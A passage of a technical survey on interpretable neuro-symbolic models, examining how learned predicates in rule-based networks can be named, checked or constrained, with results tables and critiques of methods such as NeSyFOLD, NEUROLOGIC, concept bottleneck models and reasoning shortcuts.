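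| Data set | Decision tree | Logic network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 85.6 (1) | 88.0 (44) | 78.7 |
| Stroke | 73.4 (2) | 76.2 (40) | 62.3 |
| Human activity | 70.3 (4) | 87.1 (392) | 90.8 |
| Satellite data | 79.5 (6) | 86.4 (422) | 89.0 |
| Letters | 39.7 (6) | 69.1 (189) | 94.7 |

The largest drop in score is on the letters data, where the task is to recognise one of 26 letters from 16 measurements. The logic network scored about 26 points lower than the ordinary network. Yue and Jha suggest that rules may not suit this task, since decision trees also do badly. But their trees made only six comparisons on average before choosing among 26 letters, so they may have done badly because they were too small.

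On the diabetes data, by contrast, the most readable model in the table is a tree that makes a single comparison, and it beats the ordinary network by seven points. A logic network scores 2.4 points higher than the tree but uses 44 operations instead of one. Someone who wants to understand the prediction might reasonably choose the tree.

The gap on CIFAR-10 measures what is lost by computing with gates alone. It doesn't measure what is lost by making a network readable, since nobody can read 61 million gates or the weights of an ordinary image network. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that logic networks are hard to train and soon stop improving.

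Barbiero and colleagues report that the Deep Concept Reasoner beats other interpretable models by up to 25%. However, the other models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, received only the truth values of the concepts, while the Deep Concept Reasoner could also use the embeddings to build its rules. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the embeddings, which people can't read.

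For learned predicates over pixels, the clearest loss on a single task is still pix2rule's drop to chance accuracy on XOccurs. Thresholding caused this drop, not the rule layer itself, so a better extraction method might recover much of the lost accuracy. Accuracy scores don't measure whether people would then understand the rules.

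## Can a predicate be named after training?

Cingillioglu and Russo looked for a meaning for relation 6 after pix2rule learned it, but didn't find one. Other researchers have made this search a regular step. They let a network learn its predicates, extract rules that contain numbers or placeholders, and then look for words to replace them. They nearly always find words, but it is harder to show that the words are right.

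### Convolutional filters as predicates

Predicates can come from an ordinary image classifier with no rule layer. Its last convolutional layer contains several hundred filters. For each picture, a filter produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly it responds to each part of the picture. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns each filter into a predicate by adding up the absolute values in its map. The predicate is true of a picture if the total is above the filter's average over the training pictures. A decision-tree algorithm then predicts the network's output from these truth values, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

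Townsend and colleagues tried this on VGG16, a standard image network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. They used pictures of five kinds of road scene and trained a separate network for every combination of three. The networks classified 82% to 95% of the test pictures correctly, and the rules 70% to 90%. The rules did best on desert roads, forest roads and streets, where 25 rules about 33 filters scored 90.3% and the network scored 94.7%.

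Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, use a different rule learner, FOLD-SE-M. It adds conditions to a rule one at a time so that the rule covers many pictures of a class and few others, and then learns exceptions in the same way. A rule might look like this:

```
target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X).
```

Here `54(X)` means that filter 54 is active for picture `X`, and `ab1` is an exception with its own rule.

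Neither rule learner is differentiable. Both start from a finished table of true and false values, with a row for each picture and a column for each filter, and search it for useful combinations. No gradient passes from the rules back to the filters, so the filters can't adapt to the rules as they do in pix2rule. Padalkar and colleagues hope to train the filters and rules together, because reducing each filter to true or false loses information. The naming problem is the same, though, since no training label specified what filter 54 should detect.

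Two changes make the rules shorter. Padalkar and colleagues retrain the network with Elite BackProp, which reinforces a few filters for each class and penalises the rest. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) instead groups each filter with others that have similar activation maps, and uses the group's average response to decide whether the predicate is true. The table gives the accuracy of the network and the rules, with the total number of conditions in the rules in brackets.

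| Pictures | Network | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | With sparse training | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 0.97 | 0.89 (52) | 0.92 (28) | 0.92 (12) | 0.93 (11) |
| The same plus kitchens | 0.94 | 0.81 (118) | 0.84 (49) | 0.86 (16) | 0.86 (31) |
| Desert roads, forest roads, streets | 0.96 | 0.90 (127) | 0.92 (26) | 0.91 (7) | 0.92 (18) |
| Five kinds of room | 0.85 | 0.63 (171) | 0.64 (131) | 0.67 (30) | 0.65 (83) |
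| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.73 (626) | 0.75 (418) | 0.85 (99) | 0.76 (320) |

Sparse training shortens the rules by more than half in every row, with almost no loss of accuracy. Its score on traffic signs varied a lot between runs, with a spread of 0.13. But the rules become less faithful to the network as the number of classes grows. Rules from NeSyFOLD agree with the network on 93% of pictures for two kinds of room, 67% for five and 46% for ten. With five kinds of room, even perfect predicate names would explain only the rules, which disagree with the network on a third of the pictures.

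### From a filter to a word

Townsend and colleagues named filters by hand, after looking at the ten training pictures that each filter responded to most strongly. Some were easy to name, such as three filters that responded to streets and seemed to detect bare walls, cars and crowds. Filter 88 was harder, and they settled on "grey" because some of its pictures contained large grey areas. The pictures for filter 269 included cars, a lake and some planks of wood, each in the middle of the scene. They called it `TreesMisc` and suggested that it might detect a regularity that people don't have a word for yet.

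The names made it possible to explain mistakes. One rule says that a scene with grass and no trees is a desert road:

```
desert :- grass, not tree_trunk, not tree_tops, not trees_misc.
```

Both the network and the rules misclassified one forest road as a desert road. The road had grass beside it and only a few trees, perhaps too few to activate the tree filters.

However, the word `grass` covers more than the evidence behind it. The filter responds mostly to desert pictures, and its strongest ones show desert with patches of grass. In another rule, `street :- crowd, not grass`, the second condition may therefore mean little more than "not a desert". The forest road suggests that the filter also responds to grass elsewhere, but it is only one picture. (Translating rules by hand also invites slips. Rule 7 in the paper's list has five conditions and concludes "street", but the version in words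 has three and concludes "forest".)

Padalkar and colleagues automate the naming. They use ADE20k, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For each filter, the program picks the ten photographs with the strongest response, enlarges the activation map to the size of the photograph, and keeps only the part of the photograph that the map highlights. It then gives each type of object a score:

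score(*c*) = highlighted pixels that belong to *c* / all highlighted pixels

The program adds up the scores over the ten photographs and rescales them. The name consists of the top-scoring object and any others within a chosen margin of it. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers distinguish predicates that would otherwise have the same name. After this step, the rule for class 2 might read:

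```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

Padalkar and colleagues call the score "intersection over union", but the usual measure with that name divides by the union, which is all pixels that are highlighted, belong to the object, or both. The difference can change which name a filter gets. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels, 60 of them wall and 40 bathtub, in a picture with 600 pixels of wall and 50 of bathtub. By their formula, wall scores 0.6 and bathtub 0.4. Dividing by the union gives 60/640, or 0.09, for wall and 40/110, or 0.36, for bathtub. The filter covers most of the bathtub and only a tenth of the wall, so "bathtub" seems the better name. Network Dissection, a widely used labelling method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides by the union and measures the overlap across a whole annotated collection instead of ten pictures.

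A bias towards large objects may be one reason why `wall1` and `wall3` appear in the rules for bathrooms. Another, according to Padalkar and Gupta, is that these predicates probably detect patterns on the walls, possibly tiles, and the program calls them "wall" because annotators had labelled those pixels "wall". A reader who sees only the rule would wonder why a wall should indicate a bathroom.

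Other datasets have no suitable annotations. ADE20k can't be used to name predicates for traffic signs or handwritten digits, so those predicates keep their numbers. Padalkar and colleagues suggest marking the objects with an automatic tool or naming the filters by hand. Neither would extend the method to relations. Overlap can link a filter to a region of an image, but relation 6 in pix2rule takes two objects as input, and no region corresponds to "same shape".

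### Strongest pictures and typical pictures

A name that fits the ten pictures with the strongest responses may not fit the many others for which the predicate is true. Padalkar and colleagues score a filter's response to a picture by squaring the numbers in its activation map, adding the squares and taking the square root. They count the filter as active if the score exceeds 0.6 times the filter's average score plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, the cut-off is 95, so a picture with a slightly below-average score can make the predicate true. Pictures that score 300 are poor evidence of what a picture that scores 96 contains.

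The L2 norm of a feature map (the square root of the sum of its squared values) also can't distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces maps of 14 by 14 numbers. A map with 14 in one cell and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 14, and so does a map with 1 in all 196 cells. The predicate `bathtub` could therefore be true of one picture because of a bathtub and of another because of a faint texture across the whole room.

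Padalkar and colleagues checked their predicate names on test pictures that the rules had classified correctly. For each picture, they found the rule that applied and looked at what each of its true predicates highlighted. They counted a name as successful if they could see at least one of its objects there. The success rate rose when they widened the margin, as they expected, because a wider margin gives longer names, which are easier to satisfy. If walls, floors and windows were each visible in 60% of highlighted areas whatever the filter, and independently of each other, a name that listed all three would succeed 94% of the time. A comparison with randomly chosen names of the same length would show how much of the success is due to the filter, but they don't report one.

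The result for sparse training is better evidence. Those filters had a higher success rate even though their names included fewer objects, so the increase can't be because the names were easier to satisfy.

This check also covers only predicates that are true. In the bathroom rule, it would cover `bathtub` but not `bed`. If the filter behind `bed` misses bunk beds, `not bed` holds in a bedroom with bunk beds, and the check would never reveal the error. Leaving out misclassified pictures makes such errors even harder to find, since a badly named predicate may well be easiest to notice in those pictures.

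A predicate may need a name that lists several objects. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Naming it after only one of them would then be wrong. But a list doesn't show how its parts combine. Padalkar and Gupta's program named one predicate `cabinet4_wall5`, and they couldn't tell whether it detects cabinets and walls separately or a region that contains a bit of both. In a picture with a bare wall and no cabinets, the predicate might be true on the first reading but should be false on the second.

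Another response is to name different features. Sawant and Krejčí describe sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate mixed activations into features that are easier to interpret. Rules could use these features as predicates, although someone would still have to name each one and check the name.

### Cut-offs chosen for each class

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, take predicates from any layer of a trained network and choose the cut-offs with the classes in mind. For each neuron and class, they look for the cut-off *t* with the highest purity:

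purity(*t*) = share of the class's inputs at or above *t* + share of all other inputs below *t*

A neuron that can't distinguish the class scores about 1, and a perfect one scores 2. The best neurons for each class become its predicates. Each combination of their truth values that occurs in the class becomes one conjunction in a disjunctive normal form (DNF) formula. A decision-tree algorithm then shortens the formula.

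Geng and colleagues applied this to a six-layer language model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the last layer scored 80.58%, compared with the network's 80.59%. But high purity makes such rules less informative. Average purity rose from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last. A predicate with a purity of 1.8 might be true of 90% of the sad tweets and false of 90% of the others, which makes it nearly a copy of the label. A rule that derives "sadness" from a few such predicates can be as accurate as the network but explain almost nothing about how the network recognises sadness.

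The explanation therefore has to come from the last step, which Geng and colleagues call grounding. For tabular data, they train a decision tree or search for a formula to separate the inputs for which a predicate is true from those for which it is false. On four small benchmarks, the resulting rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs and had an average of 4 to 11 conjunctions. Because the method compares only inputs from the predicate's own class, the description it finds may fit poorly on inputs from other classes, where the predicate should usually be false.

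For tweets, they hide a word and see whether a true conjunction becomes false. In the first layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words such as "the" and "of", often at the end of a tweet. In the last layer, it depended on "sad", "lost" and "depression". Hiding a word changes the input, so it gives evidence of what the rule depends on, whereas overlap shows only what tends to be present. But it tests a whole conjunction at once, so it doesn't show which predicate detects the word.

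The method also needs a list of candidates that already have names. Tables have column headings and tweets have words, but the pixels of a photograph have no names. One could hide whole objects instead of pixels, but someone would have to find and name the objects first, as with ADE20k. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that finding general ways to ground predicates remains an open problem.

### Asking a language model for the name

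A language model can choose names that aren't on a fixed list. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which language models named placeholder predicates by reading only the rules. That could work for `succ2`, but relation 23 in pix2rule is ultimately defined only by rows of weights. Gao and colleagues therefore show pictures to the language model.

Gao and colleagues' system cuts every object out of a picture, and a pre-trained image encoder turns each one into a list of numbers. The system groups similar objects into clusters while it learns the rules. Each variable in a rule stands for one cluster, so the system can retrieve the objects in that cluster. For an atom with two variables, such as `p1(V,R)`, they give a language model the objects from clusters V and R and ask what relation holds between the two sets. For an atom with one variable, they ask what property the objects share.

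They tested this on Kandinsky patterns, simple pictures of red, blue and yellow circles, squares and triangles. A picture is positive in the "one red" task if it contains a red object, and in the "one triangle" task if it contains a triangle. In the "two pairs" task, it must contain two separate pairs of objects with matching shapes, one pair with the same colour and the other with different colours. Each task had 30 training pictures and 30 test pictures, half of them positive. The table shows the best accuracy from ten runs, including for two language models from 2025 that saw the pictures and classified them directly.

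| Method | Two pairs | One red | One triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, vision transformer as encoder | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gao and colleagues, variational autoencoder as encoder | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer alone | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

With only 30 test pictures, an accuracy of 0.75 could reflect a true value anywhere between about 0.57 and 0.87, and picking the best of ten runs inflates the figure. The perfect scores are more convincing, but those tasks require only a property of a single object. Relations such as those in pix2rule matter only for the two pairs.

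For the two pairs, the system learned these rules:

```
positive :- p1(V,R).
positive :- p2(X,Y).
```

The language model described `p1` as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and `p2` as the same relation for circles. Gao and colleagues combined these into a single rule:

```
positive :- same_shape_and_different_color(X,Y).
```

This name makes the predicate sound like a comparison, but the system never compares the objects. When no relations are given, it treats `p1(V,R)` as true if the picture contains an object from cluster V and an object from cluster R. If V holds yellow triangles and R holds red ones, `p1` means only that the picture contains a yellow triangle and a red triangle. The language model based the name on the clusters, which have the same shape but different colours.

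The combined rule also covers more pictures than the two it replaces. According to the language model's descriptions, the original rules are about triangles and circles. A picture with a red square, a blue square and two matching yellow circles satisfies the combined rule but neither of the originals. The broader rule gives the right label in this case, so naming the predicates has improved the rules but made them less faithful to the system.

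Gao and colleagues checked the names by measuring the precision of the named rules (how often the label is positive when the rule applies) and their recall (how many of the positive cases the rule covers). For "one red" and "one triangle", both were 1. For the two pairs, recall was 1 but precision was lower, because the rule ignores the pair that must match in colour. These figures measure how well a name fits the task, but checking whether it fits the learned predicate would require comparing the name with the predicate on individual objects.

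A clear name doesn't mean that a predicate is useful, either. In another run on the two pairs, the system learned the rule `positive :- p(Y,R)`, and the language model described `p` as "different color, shape in triangle". The rule's precision was 0.5, about the same as guessing, since half the pictures were positive.

As a second check, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the same clusters. They conclude that all three gave the same meanings in different words. For the cluster of triangles, GPT-5 called the objects triangles, o3 added that they all point upward, and Gemini called them isosceles triangles. All three descriptions can be true of the objects in the cluster, but o3's excludes an upside-down triangle and Gemini's excludes a triangle with three unequal sides, while GPT-5's includes both.

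The questions gave the models no basis for choosing between these descriptions, because they showed only objects from inside the cluster and asked what those objects have in common. A property that nearly every object in the data has, such as a solid colour, would also have been a correct answer. Objects for which the predicate is false would help rule out names that are too broad. But if every triangle in the data points upward, only new pictures can show whether the cluster would include one that points down.

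## Can predicates be made readable from the start?

Designers can restrict a predicate's meaning before or during training so that they don't have to search for a name for it afterward. They can define it as a threshold on a known quantity, build it from predicates that already have names, train it on labels, or make it fit rules or a vocabulary from outside the network.

### Thresholds on known quantities

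In the same paper in which they split entangled units, Baugh and colleagues introduce predicates that compare a number with a learned threshold. For a numerical feature *x*, such as a person's age, the network computes

*p* = tanh((*x* − *t*)/*T*)

Training adjusts the threshold *t*. Since *p* is positive exactly when *x* exceeds *t*, a reader can replace *p* with "*x* is greater than *t*". The temperature *T* lies between 0.1 and 1, and Baugh and colleagues lower it during training to push *p* away from the middle of its range. For a threshold of 50 and an age of 50.5, *p* is 0.46 at *T* = 1 and 0.9999 at *T* = 0.1. This makes the extracted rules more likely to match the network, because few inputs still give intermediate values when training ends.

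The drawback is that a threshold learns only from examples close to it. At *T* = 1, an example five units away has about 0.0002 times the influence on *t* of an example right at the threshold. A threshold that strays far from the data hardly moves again, and may end up in the rules as a condition that is always true or always false. This may have happened in a program that Baugh and colleagues print for a breast cancer data set:

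```
a_2 = feature_0 > -269.8
a_3 = feature_0 > 186.8
a_6 = feature_1 > 58.7
t :- a_2, not a_3, not a_6.
```

(The program has two more rules, and I have rounded the thresholds.)

In the published data set, the first two columns are age and body mass index. If the program keeps that order and the original units, its first rule applies to anyone aged up to 186 with a body mass index of at most 58.7, so it would give practically everyone the same label. A reader can notice this only because the predicates are readable. If relation 6 in pix2rule were always true, nobody could tell from its name or its weights.

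On the breast cancer data, the networks with learned thresholds had an average F1 of 0.718, their extracted rules 0.765, and an ordinary network 0.725. On the diabetes data, the corresponding figures were 0.882, 0.861 and 0.896. Baugh and colleagues don't report results for both learned thresholds and the network-invented predicates they used for Covertype on the same data set, so there is no direct measurement of how much accuracy is lost by restricting predicates to thresholds.

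For images, the method still requires someone to interpret the features. If *x* is the output of a convolutional filter, "*x* is greater than 95" is only as readable as the filter. The filter predicates in NeSyFOLD already have this form, and people still had to name them. A threshold also applies to only one feature at a time. "These two objects have the same hue" depends on the difference between two numbers, so a rule made of thresholds has to divide the hues into bands and check each band separately.

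### New predicates built from given ones

A system can also define new predicates in familiar terms, as with `succ2`. Sha, Shindo and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, give an example for pictures:

```
blue_sphere(O) :- color(O,blue), shape(O,sphere).
```

This is readable as long as `color` and `shape` work as their names suggest.

The NeSy-π system learns from computer-generated scenes of objects on a table. People supply predicates for colour, shape, distance and direction, and for the slope of a row of objects. An object detector, trained beforehand on scenes with labelled objects, finds the objects and their properties, and a depth image gives their positions. The system starts with the rule that a picture is positive if it contains an object, then adds one condition at a time. It scores each rule by multiplying its average truth value on positive pictures by one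 minus its average truth value on negative pictures, so a perfect rule scores 1.

The system invents a predicate by joining several promising rules with OR. Ten rules allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, so the system limits the size of the combinations and keeps only the best ones. One invented predicate, `inv_pred61`, is true of three objects if all are green, all are blue or all are pink. A reader can see at once that it means "same colour".

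The table compares the rule learner αILP on its own with αILP plus the invented predicates.

| Pattern | αILP alone | With invented predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects close together | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Two objects on a diagonal | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Three identical objects | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Two matching pairs | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Check mark | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Parallel rows | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Perpendicular rows | 0.55 | 0.92 |
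| Square | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 26 letters, average | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Invention also cut the average training time per letter from 126 minutes to 65, because the rules became shorter.

The definitions are clear enough to reveal where they differ from the intended concept. For "close together", the system invented a predicate that is true when the distance falls into one of five neighbouring bands, which Sha and colleagues give as 15% to 40% of the table's width. This has a lower limit, so two objects that were even closer would not count as close. (The positive scenes were supposed to have objects at most a seventh of the width apart, which is below 15%, so the two figures can't be on the same scale.)

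The printed program for two matching pairs misses some correct examples, as one can see without running it. It lists three combinations of colours and three of shapes, each in a fixed order. Two green spheres and two pink cubes form a correct example, but no assignment of the objects fits both lists. The colours fit only if the green spheres come first, while the shapes fit only if the pink cubes do. The program scored 0.96 on positive pictures, so either such scenes were rare or Sha and colleagues didn't print all the rules.

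A definition that lists cases doesn't extend to new ones. Defining `same_colour` this way for the Relations Game training pictures would take 25 rules, one for each colour, and `same_shape` would take 37. Neither definition would cover the hexominoes, which have new shapes and colours. The unnamed relations in pix2rule did carry over to hexominoes, so here readable definitions would generalise less well than unreadable ones.

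Sha and colleagues also tested the letter rules on incomplete letters, made by removing one object at random. The average score on negative pictures was 0.98 when the negatives were other letters and 0.77 when they were incomplete letters. Sha and colleagues call the system robust because αILP alone scored about 0.70. But a score of 0.77 means the rules gave incomplete letters an average truth value of 0.23, compared with 0.02 for other letters. The definitions describe each letter well enough to tell it from the other 25, but often leave out details that a person would consider part of the letter.

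### Labels for every concept

When no detector exists for the primitives, people can label the concepts in the training pictures. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) gave this approach its current name. One part of the network predicts concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and another predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it, and the species prediction changes accordingly.

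How well labels fix a predicate's meaning depends on how well people chose them. In the bird experiments with neural DNF models, every bird of a species had the same list of attributes. An image network trained on such labels would have to predict a white crown even in a photograph where the crown is hidden. It could do so reliably only by recognising the species first, but the attributes are supposed to explain how the species was recognised.

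Accurate concepts can also carry information unrelated to their names, which is called leakage. Suppose two species, A and B, both have white crowns and are equally common. The concept `white_crown` is true of every bird, so it can't help tell them apart, and guessing is right half the time. But the concept network might output 0.9 for species A and 0.6 for species B. Both values round to "true", so the concept is 100% accurate, yet a label layer with a cut-off of 0.75 can use them to identify every bird's species correctly.

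The explanation "species A, because the crown is white" is now wrong, since B also has a white crown. If an expert looks at a bird of species B and corrects the white-crown value to 1, the model wrongly changes its answer to species A.

Training the two parts together encourages this behaviour. With the usual loss, an output of *q* for a true concept adds −ln *q*. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 add 0.11 and 0.51, or 0.31 on average, which is less than the 0.69 added by guessing between two species. A designer can give the concept loss more weight, but then the network can leak through a smaller difference. With outputs of 0.99 and 0.9, the average concept loss is only 0.06, so leaking still lowers the total loss until the concept loss is weighted about twelve times as heavily as the label loss.

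A rule layer can also use leaked information. On pix2rule's scale from −1 to 1, species B's value of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and species A's value of 0.9 becomes 0.8. An AND of two equally weighted literals is true when their values add up to more than 1. If the other literal has the value 0.5, the sum is 0.7 for species B and 1.3 for species A, so the AND is true only for species A. After rounding, both literals are true for both species, so the AND no longer separates them. This kind of leakage therefore shows up as a disagreement between the network and its rules.

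*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrates leakage and finds that the natural countermeasures don't fully prevent it. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) traces leakage partly to concept lists that omit something the label depends on. In the bird example, the network leaks because no concept distinguishes A from B.

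The most direct fix is to pass only true or false values to the label layer. This stops the leak in the example, but accuracy falls back to 50% unless someone adds a concept that separates the species. Havasi and colleagues let the network learn additional concepts without labels to fill these gaps. They also predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. The labelled concepts become more trustworthy, but the added ones have no names, so they have the same problem as relation 6.

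Parisini and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage, the information that concepts carry about the label and each other beyond what they should. They find substantial leakage in models that represent each concept by an embedding. Another limit of concept labels is that, when the rules are also learned, labels for some concepts may not determine the meanings of the others.

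### Rules from experts, predicates from images

Labelling every concept in every picture takes a lot of work. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, have experts write the rules instead and use them to train the predicates. Their system, NEUPRO, judges from a photograph whether a robot is breaking a safety rule. In simplified notation, one rule is

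```
unsafe :- holding(robot,scissors), close(scissors,person).
```

A pre-trained detector, Grounding DINO, finds the objects that the rule mentions and describes each with a list of numbers. A small network turns these numbers into truth values between 0 and 1. The system multiplies values joined by AND, replaces *x* with 1 − *x* for a negation, and combines alternatives with a smoothed maximum. During training, it compares the result with a label for the whole rule and passes the error back to the small network.

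Such a label doesn't show which predicate was wrong. Suppose that `holding` is 0.9 and `close` is 0.3 in a picture that people have labelled safe. Their product, 0.27, is too high. The derivative for each predicate is proportional to the other's value, so `close` receives three times as much correction as `holding`. That is right if the scissors are far from the person. If they are close but lying on a table, training mostly lowers `close` when it should lower `holding`. Training on other rules and pictures has to correct this error.

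Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on REASON, their own photographs of a real robot, which cover seven tasks. NEUPRO was at least as accurate as an ordinary classifier trained separately for each task. When judging whether an object was near something, for example, it scored 0.99 and the classifier scored 0.79. With all the tasks together, NEUPRO scored 0.92. Readable predicates didn't reduce accuracy here, but people had to write the rules, including 102 for one experiment.

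These scores are for safety judgements. To check whether the predicates kept their intended meaning, Ye and colleagues compared eight of them with human annotations. NEUPRO was more accurate than two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. But they used only five test images per predicate. A predicate that is right 55% of the time would get all five right about once in twenty attempts if the images were independent, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence.

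The transfer tests are more informative. Ye and colleagues trained predicates on some objects and tested them on others, and also used predicates from one task in another. Accuracy remained high in both cases. If `close` relied on something peculiar to one task, such as its background, it would probably have failed in a task without it. A peculiarity shared by all the tasks could still go unnoticed.

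Another experiment mostly tests the rules rather than the predicates. In it, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, whereas holding a towel there is safe. NEUPRO judged every such scene correctly, but it was given background facts about which objects are hard. If the rule requires a hard object, the system will call the towel safe even if `above` gives the wrong value for it. The towel scenes therefore provide little evidence about what `above` detects.

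NEUPRO also depends on its detector, Grounding DINO. Ye and colleagues point out that the system has no information about an object the detector misses. If it missed a pair of scissors, a correct rule about scissors and a well-trained `close` predicate would not help.

### Asking a model whether a predicate is true

A vision-language model could supply the truth values directly, without training any predicates. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) describes one such system, VisualPredicator, whose predicates are short Python programs that ask the model questions in ordinary language. The programs are readable, but whether a predicate matches its name depends on the model's answers.

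Borys and Stepanova warn that the answers can be unreliable for complex concepts such as `jug_filled`, though they don't measure this. The predicate test by Ye and colleagues gives this warning some support, since Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-VL2 did much worse than NEUPRO, especially at judging whether an object is hidden from view and whether something points at a person. In the laptop scenes, Qwen3.5 got none of the hard objects right and 96% of the soft ones, so it called nearly everything safe. With the rules in its prompt, it got 36% of the hard objects and 76% of the soft ones right. Ye and colleagues used small versions of both models, with 9 and 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

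Borys and Stepanova propose asking only about simple properties and defining complex predicates by rules. Their own system learns such rules from examples of block towers. One of them puts stone blocks at the lowest level:

```
target_z(B,Z) :- material(B,M), stone(M), z1(Z).
```

The system also learned a general definition of a tower, which let it build towers of four blocks after seeing only towers of two and three. It needed 243 examples on average to learn all its rules correctly, or 77 when Borys and Stepanova picked the examples by hand.

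But these experiments take the truth values of the simple properties as given, so they don't test whether a vision-language model would judge them better. Splitting a question also creates more chances for error. If a predicate requires three properties, and the model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. Splitting helps if the simple questions are much easier than the original. It also lets a person see which answer was wrong.

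Language models can supply the rules, too. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description in ordinary words, with a list of variables and their meanings, and ask it for a logical formula. Their example for a self-driving car is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward".

They compare each formula with an expert's by counting the combinations of values that both allow. The example has three variables and therefore eight combinations, and the expert's formula excludes one of them. Suppose the language model reversed the condition and wrote "the car moves forward only if the light is green and the road is clear". This formula excludes three different combinations, so it allows only four of the seven that the expert's formula allows. The reversed version may be what a safety engineer would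 want, since the original allows the car to drive through a red light.

Such mistakes can have permanent effects. In one type of network that Bortolotti and colleagues use, the network can never predict an output that the formula excludes, because that output gets a probability of zero. They find that language models can often write good formulas, depending on how detailed the description is, and that errors in a formula can have little effect on the network's predictions. Accurate predictions are therefore not good evidence that the formula is right. As with `pedestrian` in the driving example, even a correct formula doesn't guarantee that `green` responds to green lights.

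### What has to be known beforehand

The "between" puzzle makes it easier to compare what these methods require.

| Method | What it presupposes | What it would need for "between" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds | features with a known meaning | measurements of how much two objects differ in shape and in colour |
| Definitions from given predicates | known primitives and a way to detect them | a detector for every shape and colour |
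| Concept labels | people who label each concept | marks for which pairs match in shape and which in colour |
| Given rules | correct rules and informative pictures | the hand-written rule, and pictures that separate shape from colour |
| Questions to an outside model | reliable answers | a model that can compare small shapes, including their orientation |

Labels alone wouldn't be enough for pix2rule, whose relations would first need a hidden layer to express "same colour".

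## Can a model be accurate while its predicates mean something else?

Suppose a label is true when exactly one of two conditions, `g1` and `g2`, holds in a picture. With the two conditions as predicates, the rules are

```
y :- g1, not g2.
y :- g2, not g1.
```

A network that sees the whole picture can instead learn a single predicate `c1` that is true when exactly one of the conditions holds. The rule is then

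```
y :- c1.
```

This rule is short, matches the network exactly and is always right. But it doesn't show how the label depends on the two conditions, because the network computes their exclusive or before the rule is applied. If all four combinations of the conditions are equally common, `c1` agrees with `g1` half the time and with `g2` half the time, so using it to predict either condition would be no better than guessing.

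### Two maps whose errors can cancel

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe any model of this kind with two maps. The concept map α goes from the true concepts in a picture to the values of the learned predicates. The rule map β goes from those values to a label. If β* is the true rule, the model labels the training pictures correctly when

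β(α(*g*)) = β*(*g*)

for every combination *g* of true concepts in the training data. In the example, α turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "`c1` is true", and β copies `c1`. Training on labels depends only on the combined result, so α and β can both be wrong as long as their errors cancel.

In a reasoning shortcut, people supply the correct rule, so β = β*, and the model predicts the right labels, but α gives the concepts the wrong values. One example is the driving model whose `red_light` predicate also responds to pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues change the rule so that, in an emergency, the car may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians on the road. If the network registers pedestrians only through `red_light`, the car may now drive on when someone is in its way.

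When the network also learns the rule, the definition has to be looser, because nobody has given the predicates names that they could fail to match. Suppose `c1` is the opposite of `g1`, and `c2` is the same as `g2`. The network can learn

```
y :- not c1, not c2.
y :- c1, c2.
```

A reader who knows that `c1` means "not `g1`" can substitute it and get back the original rules. Reordering the predicates is also harmless. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if each learned predicate corresponds to one true concept, up to a one-to-one change of values, and the learned rule undoes these changes. A joint reasoning shortcut is any other pair of α and β that fits the training labels perfectly.

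Merging concepts is different from renaming them. If `c1` means "exactly one of `g1` and `g2`", it has the same value when (`g1`, `g2`) is (1, 0) as when it is (0, 1), so no substitution recovers `g1`. The predicate is therefore useless for a new task that depends on `g1` alone.

Predicates can also mix concepts without losing information. If `c1` is the exclusive or of `g1` and `g2`, and `c2` equals `g2`, the two predicates together determine `g1`. But `c1` doesn't match any single concept, so this is also a joint shortcut.

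### How many shortcuts a task allows

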